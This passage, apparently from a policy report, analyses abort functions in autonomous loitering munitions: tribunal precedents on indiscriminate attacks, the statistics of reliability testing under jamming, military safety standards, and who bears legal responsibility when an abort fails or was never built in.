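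The judges concluded that the rocket could not hit specific targets at that range. They therefore considered it irrelevant whether there were military targets in Zagreb, and they inferred from the weapon's indiscriminate character that Martić had deliberately attacked civilians. They also relied on his knowledge, finding that by 2 May the people involved knew the effects of firing the Orkan at Zagreb, and that news coverage of the first attack had removed any doubt before the second.

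The judges did not say how much inaccuracy the law allows. An error of 1,000 metres was plainly too large in Zagreb, but they did not say whether 100 metres would have been. They called the Orkan an indiscriminate weapon because of its characteristics and "the firing range in this specific instance", so it is unclear whether they would have objected to its use at shorter range against troops in open country. The rockets performed much as their designers would have expected, so the court did not have to consider a weapon that fails once in 100 uses. It also did not have to consider whether anyone must be able to stop a weapon after launch.

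A later trial at the same tribunal shows how hard it is for a court to set a numerical limit. According to SENSE's *Shelling Was Indiscriminate*, the judges convicted the Croatian generals Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač after finding that their forces had shelled four towns indiscriminately. The judges had used 200 metres as the permissible margin of error for artillery. In 2012, the appeal judges unanimously rejected that standard because the trial court had not tied it to the evidence, and a majority acquitted both men. A court setting a maximum failure rate for abort functions would likewise need evidence about the particular weapon in the conditions of the attack.

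The reasoning in the Martić judgment is still useful for assessing abort functions. The judges considered together how the weapon performed in the actual conditions, who lived in the area and what the users knew. A court could ask the same questions about an army that sent munitions over a town where signals were jammed and relied on an abort link that seldom worked there. If several aborts failed during the first day's attacks, the army would find it much harder to defend further attacks on the second.

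### What states examine in a weapons review

Reviewers under Article 36 consider a weapon's normal and expected use and do not have to imagine every possible misuse. According to Bruun and colleagues, reviewers look at the warhead's effects, how it reaches the target, the intended use and how these interact.

Expected use includes the enemy's likely response, such as jamming around its radars. A review based only on tests with a clear signal would therefore leave out conditions in which the army plans to use the weapon.

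Sweden and the United States set up formal weapons reviews in 1974, three years before states adopted Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. US Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons. British military lawyers review a weapon at several stages of its procurement. Only a minority of the parties to the Protocol have publicly described a standing procedure, and governments seldom publish their findings. It is therefore hard to know whether any state has rejected an autonomous weapon because its abort function was unreliable.

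Some governments also lack the specialists for such a review. Persi Paoli and colleagues designed their scenarios partly to help with national reviews. The scenarios cover land, sea and air operations and leave the legal conclusions to the user. A reviewer could start with a scenario in which a munition searches for radars, and add jamming, a late-arriving convoy or an operator watching several munitions.

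It is least clear whether states repeat legal reviews after software updates. The ICRC wants them to do so when an update changes what a weapon does. American policy requires a weapon to be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, but a new test does not necessarily lead to a new legal opinion. There is no public record of how often lawyers in any country repeat a review because of an update.

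An update to the target profile, the abort threshold, the lost-link delay or the command receiver needs another full review, because it can change which attacks the weapon carries out or whether anyone can stop them. Repeating the review for every small correction would be wasteful. A new map colour on the operator's screen, for example, probably doesn't need one unless it makes a warning harder to see.

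### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers send an abort command to the munition in the running example *n* times, and it works every time. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an abort function passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 30 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be about 10%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

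| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

Manufacturers can reasonably complain that such tests are demanding. Even an abort function with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, one-tenth of a 1 in 1,000 limit, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. A fair test plan therefore specifies beforehand how many extra tests will follow a failure. Otherwise the manufacturer may be tempted to explain the failure away and not count it.

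An abort test need not destroy the munition, so testers can use the same one repeatedly. That saves money, but 3,000 tests on ten munitions show mainly that those ten work. If one factory batch in 20 has badly soldered receivers, the testers may never see one. They need to test munitions from many batches, including some that have spent years in storage.

Software updates make it harder to gather enough test evidence. At ten test flights every working day, 3,000 flights take 300 working days, or more than a year. If the manufacturer changes the software every month, each version gets only about 200 flights, and 200 flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above 1.5%. Earlier results can carry over if the update leaves the abort function untouched. This is another reason to put the function in a separate receiver with its own rarely changed software. Engineers can then update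 the targeting program and keep most of the evidence that the munition will stop.

### When the abort fails because the attack went wrong

Suppose the munition selects a wrong target in 1 of every 100 engagements, and 1 abort in 10 fails. If the two failures are independent, the rate of wrong attacks that nobody stops is:

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

Now suppose that half of the wrong engagements have a cause that also disables the abort, such as a power fault that corrupts the sensor data and shuts down the receiver. The other half still have a 1 in 10 chance of a failed abort:

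0.01 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.0055, or 5.5 in 1,000

In 10,000 engagements, that means 55 unstopped wrong attacks instead of 10. The abort function now fails 55% of the time when someone needs it, although it may still fail only 10% of the time when testers try it on a fault-free munition.

The independence assumption reduces the number of tests needed from about 3,000 to 328. A manufacturer could run 299 engagements without a wrong target and 29 aborts without a failure, then multiply the two bounds to get 1 in 1,000. But the result is valid only if wrong engagements do not make abort failures more likely, and neither set of tests measures whether they do.

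To find out whether a munition's mistakes affect its abort function, testers have to try the abort after the munition has made a mistake. If mistakes occur once in 100 engagements, they would need about 2,900 engagements to collect 29. Causing mistakes on purpose is quicker. Testers can feed the munition false positions, damage a sensor, reduce the voltage or put a convincing lookalike of the target in the search area. They may not think of the fault that matters most, so they also need to study every unplanned mistake for signs that it affected the abort.

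### Jamming, stress and rare conditions

A test provides little evidence about reliability in conditions it leaves out. Suppose the abort command fails once in 2,000 attempts with a clear signal but three times in ten under jamming. If the enemy jams 40% of attacks, the overall failure rate is about 12%, which is 240 times the rate on a test range without jamming. Only 29 tests under the same jamming would almost certainly have revealed the problem by producing several failures. The M85 bomblet's tests on hard ground likewise provided little evidence about its reliability in other conditions.

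In August 2026, the ICRC asked states to keep a draft requirement for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". For an abort function, those environments should include complete jamming and an intermittent signal, like the one that disrupted the Fire Scout's lost-link routine in 2010. They should also include cold batteries, low flight behind hills, several munitions diving at once and operators at the end of a long shift. A test in which an engineer presses the abort button at a planned moment measures the performance of the radio and the munition, but not the operator's ability to recognize a mistake.

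Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations. Running 29 tests without a failure in each combination would take 928 flights and rule out only failure rates above 10%. Simulation can cover far more combinations, and engineers can connect the real receiver and computer to a simulated flight. But a simulator contains only the interference and faults that its designers know about, so flight tests still have to check its predictions.

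Testers should also count false aborts, because a receiver that stops the munition at every burst of static would pass every test for missed aborts.

### How military safety standards rate the risk

Engineers have long had to judge hazards that are too rare to measure directly. American weapons programmes use the method in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E. They list each hazard, give it a severity and a probability, and read the level of risk from a matrix.

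Any hazard that could kill someone is "catastrophic", the highest of four severity categories. In the standard's example figures, which apply over the life of one item, a catastrophic hazard is a high risk if its probability is 1 in 1,000 or more, a serious risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, and a medium risk below that. It cannot be a low risk unless the programme lowers its severity. A loitering munition has only one engagement in its life, so both joint rates calculated above would count as high. Showing by testing alone that the risk is medium would take about three million tests without a failure.

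The standard still permits a weapon with a high risk rating, but a designated official must accept the risk before the weapon exposes anyone to it, and a representative of the users must agree. The standard therefore creates a record of who accepted the risk but sets no maximum level of risk.

The Department of Defense treats software separately because the probability of software failure is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot come from historical data. Engineers can estimate how often a bearing will break from wear by measuring other bearings, but a programming mistake is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. The standard therefore rates how much control the software has and combines this rating with the severity of a possible accident to give an index from 1 to 5. The index determines how much analysis and testing the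 programme must do. The table applies this index to versions of the munition and a planning tool.

| Control category | Possible example | Index if the hazard could kill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Autonomous: nothing can intervene safely | A munition with no link and no independent safeguard | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to intervene | A munition with a usable abort function | 1 |
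| 3. Redundant: another person or system must complete the command | A munition that needs approval for each attack and has backup safeguards | 2 |
| 4. Influential: the software informs decisions | A program that suggests search areas | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | A program that counts spare parts | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. Adding an abort function moves the targeting software from the first category to the second, but the index stays at 1, so the same analysis and tests are still required. This seems right, because the abort may fail. The software that displays the warning to the operator probably also belongs in the second category, if the operator has to act on the warning immediately to prevent a death. It would then need the same analysis and tests as the targeting software.

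A programme can skip some of this work, but it must then record a high risk. The programme manager decides whether to pay for the missing analysis or ask for formal acceptance of the risk.

The standard also ranks ways of reducing a hazard, from most to least preferred: removing it through design, changing the design to reduce it, adding engineered safety devices, providing warnings, and using procedures and training. For the most severe hazards, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. A human abort depends heavily on warnings, procedures and training, whereas a circuit that physically disconnects the warhead is an engineered safety device. Limiting a munition's range so that it cannot reach a town removes the danger to that town by design.

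According to a presentation to the NDIA, an American defence industry association, analysts who draw fault trees (diagrams of how smaller failures combine into an accident) typically assume that software always fails. Under that assumption, an abort function that depended entirely on software would never work, and the rate of unstopped wrong attacks in the example would be 1 in 100. The assumption is too pessimistic as an estimate, but it gives designers a good reason to add a separate hardware cut-off.

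The original 2012 standard did not mention abort functions as a way of protecting civilians. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that a Pentagon plan of August 2022 required officials to change this, so that safety reviews of future weapons would include features such as "pre-planned post-launch abort". The resulting amendment, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), came out in September 2023. Hales's summary of the changes includes a definition of civilian harm and a new example of the requirements programmes must identify, but no abort function. A programme therefore has to record any abort requirement it has, but the amendment does not appear to create one.

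### Testing capacity in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46, arguing that it duplicated other work. The office, which reviewed the Fire Scout, checks the armed services' own testing and reports to Congress. The services still run their own tests, but they also want their programmes to succeed, which makes the loss of independent staff more serious.

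The Pentagon has tried to field weapons and software faster. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had created a manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo that aims to reform the lengthy approval process for weapons that shoot down drones.

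These measures don't necessarily weaken safety testing, and AI tools could help engineers write and run more tests. But if software changes more often while fewer independent testers check it, each version will probably get less scrutiny. There is also disagreement about which weapons need the special checks. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and a programme that avoids the label may also avoid the senior review in Directive 3000.09.

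Since July 2025, Ukraine has invited foreign companies to test their weapons there through its defence technology agency, Brave1. These trials expose a weapon to real jamming, which few test ranges can reproduce. They are less useful for measuring abort failures, because nobody controls the conditions and units under fire may not record every attempt to stop a weapon. NATO's innovation programme, DIANA, has a network of more than 100 test centres, but there is little public information about whether any of them tests abort functions under attack.

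### What a reviewer could reasonably demand

A reviewer can ask the army to state, before testing begins, how often the abort may fail and why that rate is acceptable. The reviewer can't reasonably demand three million test flights, or even 3,000 for every version of a cheap munition. The acceptable rate should depend on the number of planned launches and the people nearby. A failure rate of 1 in 10 might be tolerable for a few munitions over empty sea but unacceptable for 10,000 over farmland.

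The reviewer should then ask for separate results for each important condition, because an average can look acceptable even when the function almost never works under jamming. For a munition like the one in the example, a sensible minimum might be 299 aborts without a failure using the real receiver in a laboratory, plus 29 in flight under each of the main kinds of interference. Some of those flights should begin with a deliberate targeting error, which trained operators should have to catch without knowing when it will happen. People outside the programme should choose the faults and see the raw records.

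After each update, engineers can repeat the laboratory tests automatically, and repeat the flight tests if the change could affect the abort. Once the weapon is in service, its records can add evidence. If one abort in 100 fails, as an army might believe, four or more failures in the first 100 real attempts would happen only about 2% of the time. That many failures would be a good reason to suspend the weapon's use near civilians while engineers look for the cause.

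If the army cannot provide this evidence, the reviewer can still approve the munition, but only for the conditions the tests covered, and require commanders in other conditions to plan as if the abort function did not exist. A 90-minute search near a village would then have to be lawful without operator intervention, and in most cases it would not be.

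## Who is responsible when an abort fails or was never built in

However carefully an army tests its abort function, some wrong attacks will still go ahead. Suppose the munition in the running example mistakes a bus for a radar truck and kills ten passengers. Responsibility for their deaths depends partly on why nobody stopped the attack:

- The operator sent an abort command in time, but the receiver had a fault that careful testing had not revealed.
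- The receiver failed under jamming, as the army's own tests had shown it often would.
- The abort function worked and the operator saw the bus, but did nothing.
- The munition had no abort function.

### How the law holds states and individuals responsible

A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, as Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The rule comes from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Lawyers widely regard these articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty.

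Attribution to the state is straightforward in all four cases, because soldiers' conduct counts as the state's even when they disobey orders. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the state always remains responsible through the commander who authorizes the weapon's use. If future weapons could change their own operating rules, Pacholska suggests treating their conduct like that of a state organ.

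Establishing a breach is harder. The general articles do not require intent or negligence, but a particular rule of IHL may. A state that commits a breach must make full reparation and, where necessary, give assurances that it will not happen again. The passengers' families would usually depend on their own government to bring the claim.

A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. Additional Protocol I covers "wilful" attacks on civilians that cause death or serious injury. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, covers intentional attacks on civilians whether or not anyone is hurt. The two treaties may therefore lead to different results for the same commander.

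| State of mind | Example | War crime under Protocol I? | Under the Rome Statute? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | A commander wants the munition to hit buses | Yes | Yes |
| Practical certainty | A commander knows the munition will attack a bus | Yes | Yes |
| Recklessness | A commander knows this may well happen and accepts the risk | Yes, according to the ICRC | Disputed; many scholars say no |
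| Negligence | A commander carelessly fails to read the test report | No | No, except through command responsibility |

### A malfunction nobody could foresee

If nobody could have known about the faulty receiver, nobody is guilty of a war crime. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) expects autonomous weapons to commit serious violations of IHL without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and thinks nobody should face criminal liability in those cases.

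The state may not have broken any rule either. The commander sent the munition to attack military radars, so nobody chose to target civilians. If the planners could not have expected the deaths and took all feasible precautions, the state can argue that the deaths were an accident in a lawful attack. It would then owe the families no reparation, though it might offer a voluntary payment.

The United States said in a 2021 paper for the expert group that unintended harm from an equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland had argued in 2017 that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and resulting harm, "including due to malfunction". These statements conflict less than they seem to. Switzerland was referring to *unlawful* acts, which leaves open whether a malfunction makes an attack unlawful. The American words "as such" also leave room for an earlier breach,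 such as inadequate testing. A malfunction is therefore a convincing defence only if the state can show that reasonable care would not have prevented it.

A state might also plead *force majeure*, which excuses a breach when an unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes compliance materially impossible. Under the Commission's articles, a state cannot use this excuse if it has assumed the risk of the event. That exception could matter for a weapon used in large numbers. If one launch in 1,000 ends in a wrong attack that nobody can stop, an army that launches 1,000 munitions has about a 63% chance of at least one such attack. The army can foresee that such an attack will probably happen, even if it cannot foresee what the munition will hit.

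Crootof would close this gap with "war torts", an international equivalent of tort law, the part of civil law that deals with injuries. Crootof notes that tort law developed with the Industrial Revolution. War torts would make states liable even for unintended wrongs. For autonomous weapons, Crootof argues for strict liability, under which the state would have to pay even if nobody had been careless.

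Strict liability would also give armies a financial reason to improve their abort functions. Suppose a better receiver costs $1,000 per munition and prevents one wrong attack in every 1,000 launches, and the state would owe the victims of that attack $2 million. Fitting the receiver to 1,000 munitions would cost $1 million and save the state $2 million in compensation. A state that owed the victims nothing would bear the expense without any saving.

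There are reasonable objections to a compensation rule. States would have to agree to pay, and a rich army might treat compensation as the price of taking risks. A rule covering only autonomous weapons could also encourage armies to use artillery, even where artillery kills more civilians. Reisman (2013) asks more broadly why a state that lawfully kills or injures civilians owes them no remedy. Compensating all such harm would remove the incentive to use artillery, but it would cost states much more and be harder to negotiate.

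### Honest and reasonable mistakes

In a malfunction, equipment fails, whereas in a mistake of fact, a person acts on a false belief. Pacholska gives the example of villagers who flee an attack at night carrying machetes for protection. A military base's defensive system identifies them as a threat, the villagers do not respond to warnings, and human sentries wrongly confirm that they are hostile. The commander then authorizes fire, and the base attacks civilians even though everyone involved may have acted carefully.

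Lawyers disagree about whether this violates the principle of distinction. Some read the rule as objective, so that attacking civilians is unlawful whatever the attacker believed. They point out that the treaty requires wilfulness for the war crime but does not mention it in the basic rule. Others reply that *directing* an attack at civilians implies some intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake can remove.

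Supporters of the second reading also note that states often compensate victims of such mistakes without admitting legal responsibility. Pacholska finds this unconvincing, because states also pay for obvious violations without admitting responsibility. The better evidence is a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of at least two decisions that Pacholska reads as including a subjective element in the principle of distinction. This modest support makes the second reading somewhat stronger at present.

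A court can often avoid the dispute over distinction by asking whether the attacker took enough care. In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. The court thought the missile crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but it found that Russia had not taken proper measures to verify the target. The court was applying the right to life, so its judgment does not settle the dispute over distinction.

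If the munition's operator studied a clear picture and mistook the bus for a radar truck, a court could ask whether a reasonable operator would have made the same error. If nobody looked, nobody formed a belief about the bus, so the relevant belief is the commander's belief at activation that the munition could tell buses from radars. That belief is reasonable only if good evidence supports it, so an army without adequate test results would struggle to use this defence.

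### A defect the army knew about

The army's position is much weaker if its tests showed that half of abort commands fail under jamming. Relying on the abort function in a jammed area near civilians would then probably breach the rule of precautions, and perhaps the rule of proportionality.

A commander who knew the test results and accepted the danger to civilians may have been reckless. Recklessness could be enough for a war crime under Protocol I or national law, but perhaps not at the International Criminal Court.

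However, the knowledge may be spread across several people. An engineer may know about the defect, while the commander who launches the munition has not seen the results. Both may then lack the state of mind that a war crime requires. State responsibility fits this case better because it covers the whole organization, including its failure to pass on a warning.

Repeated errors make it harder to plead ignorance. In *"Mistakes" in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) examined the US military's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and found that mistakes were far more common than officials generally acknowledged, and that some were the predictable result of a system that did little to learn from them. They argue that several international courts have accepted recklessness as criminal intent, but they expect more from enforcing a state's duty to correct faulty systems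 than from prosecuting more individuals.

The study does not cover autonomous weapons, but its argument about repeated errors may be even stronger for software, because every copy can contain the same fault. The first strike on a bus might be an unforeseeable accident. If the army learns that a software fault caused it and then sends a weapon running the same version over another busy road, a second strike involves a known defect.

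### An operator who could have stopped the attack

The operator who recognized the bus and had time to abort breached the duty to cancel the attack. The state is responsible for that omission even without proof that the operator wanted the passengers to die.

It is less clear whether the operator committed a war crime. The operator had no unlawful intent when the munition was activated and did nothing after seeing the bus. Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act "when under a duty to do so", and some national laws allow such prosecutions. But the states negotiating the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions, and Bo and colleagues find that lawyers dispute whether customary law contains one. Failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, though a court may treat it as evidence of intent.

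An operator who was merely careless is more likely to face military discipline than prosecution for a war crime. After an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 service members but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime.

*Command responsibility* makes commanders criminally responsible if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, it can be enough that a military commander *should have known* about the crimes. A commander who learns that operators routinely let the munition strike civilian vehicles, and does nothing, could be guilty, but only if the operators' failures to abort were themselves crimes. Whether such omissions are crimes is disputed.

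An abort function can also shift blame to the operator, who may become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* warns that responsibility for decisions made jointly by a person and a machine can be hard to apportion. In the earlier timing example, even operators who always recognized the mistake sent only 31% of aborts early enough for the less agile munition. It would be unfair to blame an operator for the other 69%, and the people who chose and relied on that design bear more responsibility.

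### A weapon with no abort function

If the munition had no abort function, nobody can be blamed for failing to use one, so the investigation has to focus on earlier decisions. Leaving the function out does not in itself breach existing law. The state may still be responsible if the commander could have chosen an abortable weapon, if the attack was indiscriminate, or if the state is a party to Protocol I and never carried out the required legal review. Bo and colleagues note that other states rarely take action over a missing review unless it is connected with an unlawful attack.

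A commander who launches a munition knowing that it will probably hit civilians, and that nobody will be able to stop it, may be acting recklessly. The launch is the commander's own conduct, so a prosecutor does not need to rely on command responsibility.

Command responsibility is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. It requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that a robot cannot have the mental state needed to commit one. It also requires the commander to have had effective control over the subordinate. Some lawyers would extend the doctrine to treat the weapon as the subordinate, and would find effective control where the commander can supervise the weapon and abort its mission. This would make it easier to prosecute a commander whose weapon had an abort function than one whose weapon did not, so an army could reduce its commanders' legal risk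 by leaving the function out. Courts can avoid this result by judging the decision to launch a weapon that nobody can control.

### What logs and investigations have to show

An investigator cannot assign blame fairly from a record containing only "no abort". The operator may have overlooked the bus, seen it too late, lacked permission to act, or sent a command that never arrived. The table lists records that would help distinguish these cases.

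| Record | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- |
| The picture and warnings on the operator's screen | Whether the operator could have recognized the bus |
| The start of the dive, and the other munitions the operator was watching | How much time and attention the operator had |
| Abort commands sent, received and carried out | Whether the operator, the link or the munition failed |
| Orders about who could abort, and past punishments for false aborts | Whether the operator was free to act |
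| Software version, settings and the people who approved them | Whether an earlier decision caused the error |
| Test results and earlier incidents, with the names of those informed | Who knew about a defect |

The logged times need to be accurate. Suppose the less agile munition has to begin turning five seconds before impact, and the operator sends the command six seconds before impact. If transmission takes one second, the command arrives just in time. But if the operator's clock is two seconds fast, the log will record the command as sent four seconds before impact, which would have been too late. Investigators could then blame the operator for the munition's failure.

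If the munition explodes, it will probably destroy any records stored on board. It can transmit them during flight, but jamming may block the transmission in the cases where investigators most need to know what the receiver did. A recorder built to survive the explosion would help if the army could recover it from enemy territory. At a minimum, the operator's station should keep its own record of what the screen showed and every command.

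Investigators also cannot fully tell from logs why learned software selected a target. Logs can show the software's inputs and outputs, but often not how it reached its result. Investigators can run the recorded images through the same software version to see whether the error recurs. If it does, the army has good reason to suspend that version.

The United States and the United Kingdom have argued that automatic records could make investigations easier. This is plausible only if somebody preserves the records and lets investigators see them. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS would have required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents, but it did not mention logs. Outside investigators usually depend on the state's cooperation. Hathaway and Khan found that American investigations had relied on inadequate video, inaccurate strike logs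 and units investigating themselves. A separate team should therefore secure the records before the unit involved decides what happened.

### Designers and manufacturers

A private company's conduct does not usually count as the state's. It can if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own. The state remains responsible for its own failures, such as buying the munition without a proper legal review.

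Convicting a designer of helping to commit a war crime would be difficult. The Rome Statute requires the designer to have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, so knowing that the receiver was unreliable would probably not be enough. The link between the designer's work and the crime could also be hard to prove, because several teams may have written the software years before the war began. Bo and colleagues consider this link easier to establish if developers program or update the weapon during the conflict.

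Civil claims require less proof of intent than criminal charges do. A post on the legal website Rethinking SLIC suggests negligence claims against programmers and manufacturers. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that the US military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but that "you don't really have liability in war". A purchase contract can require the supplier to disclose faults and pay for repairs, but it will not usually give the passengers' families a claim of their own.

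American law also protects military suppliers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court barred claims over the design of military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that only the supplier knew of. This defence would probably protect a company that built a munition without an abort function to the Pentagon's specifications, but not one that delivered badly soldered receivers, because those munitions would not have met the specifications.

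Victims of an attack in war might have no legal claim. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Relatives of some of the victims sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both because they arose from combat, without deciding whether Aegis was defective.

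As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided who is responsible for a failed or missing abort function in an autonomous weapon. There may be military disciplinary decisions or private settlements that are not public.
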